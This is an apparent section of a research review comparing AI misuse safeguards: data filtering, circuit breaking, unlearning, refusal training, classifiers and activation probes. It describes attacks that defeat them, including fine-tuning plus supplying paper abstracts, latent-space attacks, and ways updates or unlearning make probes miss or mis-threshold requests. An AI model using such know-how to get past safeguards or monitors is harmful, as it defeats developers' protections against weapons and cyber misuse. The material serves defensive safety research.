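O'Brien and colleagues ran one of the most thorough tests of two safeguards in the same model, although neither was refusal training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more science and instructions.

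To build their filters, they had Llama 3.3 70B pick out technical terms from papers on dangerous biology, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of its targets, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The strong filter dropped every flagged document in both stages of training. The weak filter did so only in the first stage. In the second, a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless, which reduced the share of documents dropped from 9.36% to 4.96%. Their most elaborate filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

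They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to finished models. They also added latent adversarial training (LAT) to some versions. In LAT, an adversary alters the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour while the model learns to resist it.

They tested knowledge with two versions of WMDP's biology questions. One was their stricter multiple-choice set. In the other, called cloze, the model doesn't see a list of options. The researchers instead calculate how probable the model finds each of the four answers, adjust for length, and take the most probable one. Guessing scores 25% on both. The model page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, from the non-profit lab that led the study, gives these scores before any attack:

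| Safeguards | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Circuit breaking and LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking and LAT | 30.0% | 23.9% | 43.5% |
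| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 39.5% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.8% | 24.0% | 42.1% |

Before any attack, combining the safeguards made little difference. Adding a filter to circuit breaking without LAT lowered the multiple-choice score by about four points, but it also lowered the MMLU score by two to four points. With LAT, adding a filter didn't lower the multiple-choice score. Models with one safeguard already scored close to chance, so a second could hardly lower the score further. A developer who tested only before an attack could easily conclude that one safeguard was enough.

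The unfiltered model also had much less knowledge than other models of its size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. Filtering might leave more of the dangerous knowledge in a model that learns more from each document.

### What survives an attack

The benefits of combining the safeguards showed when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models. Their attacks changed the prompt, the activations or the weights. In the few-shot attack, the prompt contained 16 biology questions with correct answers. In the latent-space attack, they searched for changes to the activations that made the model answer correctly. They also fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers over 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and then repeated this fine-tuning with harmless Wikipedia text.

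| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | Some protection | More protection | Strong protection |
| Latent-space attack | Strong on cloze, weaker on multiple choice | Strong on multiple choice with LAT | Better than filtering alone |
| Harmless fine-tuning | No knowledge returned | Protection soon failed | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous papers | Scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's | Protection soon failed | Similar to filtering alone, perhaps slightly better |

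The fine-tuning results show the main advantage of filtering. Circuit breaking leaves suppressed knowledge in the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a little tampering restored the scores to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models, by contrast, had to learn the subject from the attacker's data.

The harmless fine-tuning result means that a company adapting an open model to its own documents could disable circuit breaking by accident. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, as it did in Maini and colleagues' experiments with maths problems. Circuit breaking and refusal might then fail together, so P(B | A) in the arithmetic above would be high. With filtering, the model would still lack the knowledge, so P(B | A) would be much lower.

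A determined attacker could probably go beyond 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only proxy knowledge. Nobody has established how hard it would be to assemble truly dangerous data, or how well a model would learn from it.

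### Facts in the prompt

Filtered models can still use facts in the prompt, and a model with a search tool might find those facts itself. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. They asked it to make each question hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

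Filtered models with circuit breaking did poorly even when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking acts on activations, so it doesn't matter whether the facts come from the weights or from the user. This is the study's clearest case of one safeguard compensating for the other's weakness. Filtering held up against fine-tuning but failed when the prompt contained the facts, while circuit breaking did the reverse.

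But an attacker can exploit both weaknesses at once. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, none of their safeguards held, alone or combined. Fine-tuning had removed the circuit breaking, and the abstracts supplied the knowledge the filter had kept out. Combining the two safeguards helps a lot against someone who can only write prompts, but much less against someone who has the weights and the right documents.

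The test may make this attack look easier than it is in practice. Each abstract contained the answer in a few sentences, and the model only had to find it. A real attacker would have to find the right papers among many unhelpful ones, and some laboratory skills may not be in print. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a model with a search tool adds little if the attacker could search without it. That is more convincing for an expert than for a novice, who might find the papers but need the model to explain them. The questions don't measure how much a model helps by explaining papers.

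Circuit breaking also has a drawback here, because a biosecurity researcher who wants a summary of the same paper would get poor answers. With filtering alone, a company that keeps its weights private could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. Adding circuit breaking would interfere with how trusted users work with those papers.

### Adding more layers to filtering

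A second safeguard doesn't always add protection. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reinforce filtering by teaching their models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect facts and mixed these versions into the last stage of training. This slightly slowed learning in some of the fine-tuning tests, but in others the models often scored higher than with filtering alone. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

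Unlearning after filtering also seems to add little. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) studies medical knowledge, as Rathi and Radford's experiments do, in models with up to about a billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. They then compared adding RMU after pretraining with adding gradient ascent during pretraining, which took one step on the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps.

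They measured protection by how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train each model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Of the subjects they wanted to keep, biology was the closest to medicine. The last column shows the damage to biology, measured as the rise in loss on correct answers to biology questions.

| Safeguards, model with 1.03 billion parameters | Tokens needed to catch up | Compared with filtering | Damage to biology |
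|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0× | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4× | 0.59 |

RMU increased the effort an attacker needed by about half and did the most damage to the model's performance in biology. Gradient ascent during pretraining increased that effort twentyfold and did much less damage. The advantage of gradient ascent over filtering also grew with model size, from about threefold at 113 million parameters. Adding unlearning to filtering may therefore be worthwhile mainly if the unlearning happens during pretraining.

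Timing affects filtering and gradient ascent differently. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is far less effective if it begins only near the end of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi got more resistance when gradient ascent began late. In a 521-million-parameter model, however, a late start did more damage to knowledge they wanted to keep.

Even the best result comes from a short attack of two million tokens, about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the model. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack for longer, the advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

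The number of tokens an attacker needs varies widely between studies. Document filtering delayed recovery for only 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens from the forget set to recover, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind after 305 million. Part of the difference may come from what the studies measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which would help less with a quiz on specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that let the attacker catch up fastest. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than these totals.

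### Models that have learned to refuse

The filtering studies described so far in this section measured knowledge, not refusals. According to EleutherAI, the main models in O'Brien and colleagues' study had no training after pretraining except, in some versions, circuit breaking. The models don't follow instructions and have no tendency to refuse, so experiments on them can measure how filtering affects u in the risk formula but not how it affects r.

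A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer. O'Brien and colleagues took two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, whose instruction tuning had included refusals, and added circuit breaking to each. GPT-4o rated the replies to 250 harmful requests on compliance and on how correct and specific the help was, so the score reflects both r and u. Higher scores mean more harmful help.

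| Added safeguard | Few-shot attack, standard / filtered model | Full fine-tuning, standard / filtered | Fine-tuning with LoRA, standard / filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.34 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.41 |
| Circuit breaking and LAT | 0.09 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.50 |

Without circuit breaking, the filtered model did no better than the standard one after harmful fine-tuning. Its slight average advantage, mentioned earlier, came from the versions with circuit breaking. Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked better than either safeguard alone, although the scores were still high.

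The few-shot results are less consistent. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave a lower score than either alone. Adding LAT lowered the standard model's score to 0.09 but raised the filtered model's from 0.25 to 0.70. Each of these safeguards had looked useful in some other combination, so a developer can't assume that adding one more will help.

It isn't clear why this happened. The models are small, and the scores have no error bars, so some of the variation could be chance. The filtered model's published name also suggests that its pretraining data included rewritten pages and refusals, in which case filtering wasn't the only difference between the two models. Most importantly, Maini and colleagues filtered general harmful content such as fraud and abuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the need to understand harm applies to propensities but not to technical knowledge. If so,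 filtering virology might interact with refusal training differently.

Some researchers try to combine removal and refusal in a single method, as in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Its tests include questions about named authors. Knowledge about authors is easier to study safely than knowledge about weapons, but it is also much easier to separate from everything else a model knows.

Rathi and Radford's experiment is still the closest to a test of both safeguards on a technical subject. Their token removal model knew less medicine than the unfiltered model and refused more medical questions, so r rose and u probably fell. This is better than the illustrative trade-off, where lower usefulness had to make up for weaker refusals. But they measured knowledge and refusals in separate tests and didn't try to jailbreak the model. Their results don't show how useful its answers would be once an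 attacker got past its refusal training, which is what P(B | A) depends on.

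## How do developers combine knowledge removal, refusal and monitoring?

Refusal training and knowledge removal both change the model itself. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can also put safeguards around it, such as classifiers that check requests and replies, probes that monitor the model's activations, and rules about who may use it. A system separate from the model can then detect dangerous requests.

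| Safeguard | What it checks | Effect of removing knowledge from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | The text of requests and replies | None, if the classifier keeps the knowledge |
| Activation probe | The model's activations | Detection may get worse |
| Trusted access | Who the user is | None on the check, but approved users lose the knowledge too |

### Classifiers that keep the knowledge

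An input classifier checks a request before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the reply before the user sees it. Both can be language models, so a developer can remove virology knowledge from the assistant but keep it in the classifier. The classifier might catch a disguised request that the assistant doesn't recognise as dangerous. This answers much of Barez and colleagues' concern about blind spots, at least for a developer who controls the whole system.

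The arrangement fails if the developer builds the classifier from the same filtered model, because the classifier will have the same gaps. Publishing the classifier's weights is also risky, since a language model trained to output only "safe" or "unsafe" may still contain a lot of virology knowledge, and an attacker could fine-tune it to write answers instead.

Classifiers of this kind are expensive to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking every conversation with a second, similarly capable language model could double the cost of running the first. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations the model has already computed.

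The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also combined a probe with a language model that acts as a second classifier. If s is the probe's score for a prompt, and τ₁ and τ₂ are a low and a high threshold, the combined system decides like this:

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{allow} & s\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{flag} & s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

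When the system sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second classifier, it made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and this research informed their design.

Unlearning could still cause a combined system to miss requests, even if the second classifier, a language model, keeps all its knowledge. Suppose the system sends a request to the language model when the probe's score is between 0.2 and 0.8. A disguised request scores 0.5, and the language model flags it. If unlearning lowers the probe's score to 0.1, the system allows the request without sending it to the language model.

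Probes also have weaknesses unrelated to unlearning. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Averaging token scores is part of the problem. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.002. One of their designs uses the highest token score instead, which is 1 in this example. Their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe, so developers still need other safeguards.

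### What unlearning could do to a probe

A linear probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, where the developer sets w and b by training on labelled prompts. If unlearning shifts the activation by δ, the score changes by w·δ. Even a large shift may therefore leave the score unchanged if it is at right angles to w, while small shifts can matter if many of them point along w.

RMU would be an extreme case if it worked perfectly, because every hazardous token would have the same activation, c**u**, at the chosen layer and would therefore score

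$$c\,(w\cdot\mathbf{u})+b$$

The probe would then give all hazardous requests the same score at that layer. Since **u** is random, that score could fall on either side of the threshold, so the probe might flag all of these requests or none.

Developers can prevent this by placing the probe before the first layer that unlearning edits. An activation depends only on its own layer and earlier ones, so the probe gives any prompt the same score as it did before unlearning. RMU edits only three layers, which leaves room for such a probe. Gradient ascent and NPO usually change the whole model, so they leave no unedited layer to probe.

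A developer can also train a new probe after unlearning. If RMU has pushed the model's activations on hazardous text towards one large vector, that text should be easy to recognise. The new probe might therefore detect virology well but distinguish poorly between an attacker's question and a vaccine researcher's. Rathi and Radford's probes on token-filtered models had a similar problem distinguishing between two medical fields.

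### Probes after ordinary updates

Better evidence exists on how well probes work after other changes to a model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and retested the probes without retraining them. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

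The updates were either compression or LoRA fine-tuning. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, update, layer, probe type and training run. A probe counted as unusable if its AUC fell below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUC | Tests where AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Tests where the probe became unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit compression | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other compression of weights | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
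| Compression of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Compression did little harm to the probes, but fine-tuning often harmed them. The harm also varied by type of probe. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal data, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and only 8% for probes that separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones that merely sound unsafe.

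Refusal training can weaken a probe, so a developer who adds refusals may make monitoring worse even without removing any knowledge. In a smaller set of tests, the probes for harmful requests lost accuracy mainly after updates aimed at safety.

Unlearning was not among the twelve updates. The closest was an adapter trained to rewrite text without its personal data. This teaches a model to leave information out of its replies but isn't meant to make it forget anything. Duan reports that this training did the most damage to the probes for personal data. By analogy, unlearning virology might do the most damage to a probe for dangerous biology. But the personal-data probes also lost a lot of accuracy under other fine-tuning, so they may be fragile in general.

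The damage was usually easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC. The distinction each probe relied on was usually still present in the activations and had only moved. The repair may not work as well after RMU, because no map can restore differences between hazardous prompts if unlearning has given them all the same activation.

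### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

A probe can keep a high AUC and still fail in use. AUC depends only on how prompts rank against each other, while a deployed probe flags every prompt that scores above a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the threshold to flag the top 1%, about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the AUC stays the same, but the probe flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

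Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a nearly identical case. They tested 16 updates between publicly released models in 18 comparisons, keeping each probe and its 1% threshold fixed. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison it fell by at least half, so the probe had become more permissive than the developer intended. AUC changed by at most 0.0058, so Duan's criteria would have missed all of these failures.

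Their updates were version upgrades and ordinary further training, not unlearning. Unlearning could cause a more uneven shift because it changes activations most on text that resembles the forget set. The false alarm rate might rise or fall sharply for harmless biology questions while staying the same for other prompts.

To correct the threshold, a developer can score a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated model and again choose the score that only 1% of them exceed. After unlearning, this set should include many harmless questions close to the removed subject. It must also contain no harmful prompts. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a 1,000-prompt set with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold rose so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

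After unlearning, a developer has to test at least whether the model still refuses, whether its probes still score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, and whether the old thresholds still produce an acceptable number of false alarms. A classifier that takes only text as input needs less testing, although the unlearned model may write replies unlike any in the classifier's training data.

### Why open-weight developers remove knowledge

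Most of these outside safeguards disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifier or the probe, and there is no list of approved users. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out that a developer is also less able to monitor a widely distributed model or update its safeguards. Only protections inside the weights remain. These include refusals, but fine-tuning can undo refusals more easily than it can data filtering.

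Developers in China have another reason to remove hacking ability. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the government has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship Qwen model.

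The most detailed public figures come from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot removed security-related material from the model's training and measured the effect on tasks that required exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores from Moonshot's tests:

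| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the rest of the new training had made the model so much better at hacking than K3 that the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

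The timing of the removal helps explain why the effect was small. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot removed security material from two later stages: mid-training, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This kept the model from learning more about security but didn't remove anything K3 already knew.

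Hacking ability may be harder to remove than knowledge of virology. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and a model that is very good at reading and writing code can work out many attacks for itself. The test also gave the model the program's source code and a short hint, and filtering offers little protection when the model is given some of the relevant facts.

Moonshot wanted only to ensure that its open weights didn't "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's open model scored higher in the same test, and Maier reports Moonshot's view that closed models released at least three months earlier were also stronger. Because this standard is relative to other models, a developer needs to remove less knowledge each time a competitor releases a more capable model.

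### What open-weight developers report about refusal

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that its safeguards were easy to bypass. Its predecessor, K3, seems to have refused less. In a joint test by British and American government institutes, K3 helped with exploit development and other offensive tasks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The two tests used different requests, so they don't measure how much refusal improved.

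These results show that a large model can refuse almost all plain requests after some data on a dangerous subject is removed from its training. They don't show whether the removal helped or hurt refusal, because K3.1 Pro also received a lot of other new training. Moonshot trained one version with the removal and one without, so it could have tested this, but it reported how they compared on hacking ability and not on refusal.

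OpenAI likewise filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. There appears to be no published comparison of how often those models refuse with and without the filtering.

Some open-weight developers rely mainly on refusal. The AI company Reflection released Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) describes filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but Reflection left filters for particular hazards to future models. As a result, Beam kept a lot of sensitive knowledge. It scored 52% on the text questions of a virology test on which human experts scored 21.1%. On Reflection's own safety test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

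Beam's development also shows how much ordinary training can change refusal rates. Reflection trained one copy of the model for safety and another for ability, then trained a final model to imitate both. Reinforcement learning made the safety copy 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests, in relative terms, but 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. The final stage partly reversed this, making the model 4.4% worse at refusing harmful requests and 9.9% better at answering harmless ones. Comparisons of refusal before and after unlearning should allow for shifts of this size from other training.

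In an earlier version of the project, Reflection compared safety copies with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters that had the same training. The larger one refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests, but its pass rate on harmful requests was 3.1% lower. That fits the idea that a more capable model can better tell harmless requests from harmful ones. But a larger model is more capable in many ways, so the result doesn't show that hazardous knowledge caused the difference.

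Reflection also used a scoring method that would suit unlearned models. On a test of advanced biology, a judge counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined, so wrong or garbled answers didn't count as refusals. Beam declined 4.9% of the questions. It correctly answered 37.9% of all the questions, or 39.8% of those it didn't decline. Reporting all three figures for a model before and after unlearning would show whether it had become less willing to answer, less knowledgeable or both.

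### Why closed developers keep it

A company that keeps its weights private has less need to remove knowledge than one that releases them, because it can use classifiers and probes on every user's requests, change them when they fail, and close accounts. It also has more to lose by removing knowledge, because many of its customers have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. A doctor may need to recognise anthrax, a vaccine researcher has to know how a virus spreads, and a security team has to find flaws before attackers do. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks for their probes partly because harmful requests look so much like valuable defensive ones.

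People who use open models have the same need. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. But an open-weight developer can't give defenders the knowledge without giving it to attackers too.

A closed developer can limit who gets access to its model. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work. This safeguard depends on the model keeping its knowledge, since the approved organisations would have little use for a version without it. It can fail if the company misjudges applicants or if approved accounts are stolen or shared. Independent researchers may also find it hard to qualify.

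Anthropic has also worked on filtering weapons information out of pretraining data. A developer that keeps its model weights private could combine filtering with trusted access by training two models, a filtered one for the public and a full one for approved users, but it would have to pay for a second pretraining run. Unlearning would be cheaper, since one pretrained model could supply both versions. Keeping the weights private also gives better protection against the fine-tuning that often reverses unlearning, although a company that sells fine-tuning would have to check whether its customers' training restores the removed knowledge.

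Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. For those requests, the effect is similar to knowledge removal, because the model that answers can do less harm. Sending requests elsewhere does not change the stronger model's weights, so its refusals and the activations that a probe would read are unaffected. If the safeguards send a harmless question to the weaker model by mistake, the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. If they miss a dangerous request, it reaches a model with all its knowledge, and the only remaining safeguards are that model's refusal training and any check on its reply.
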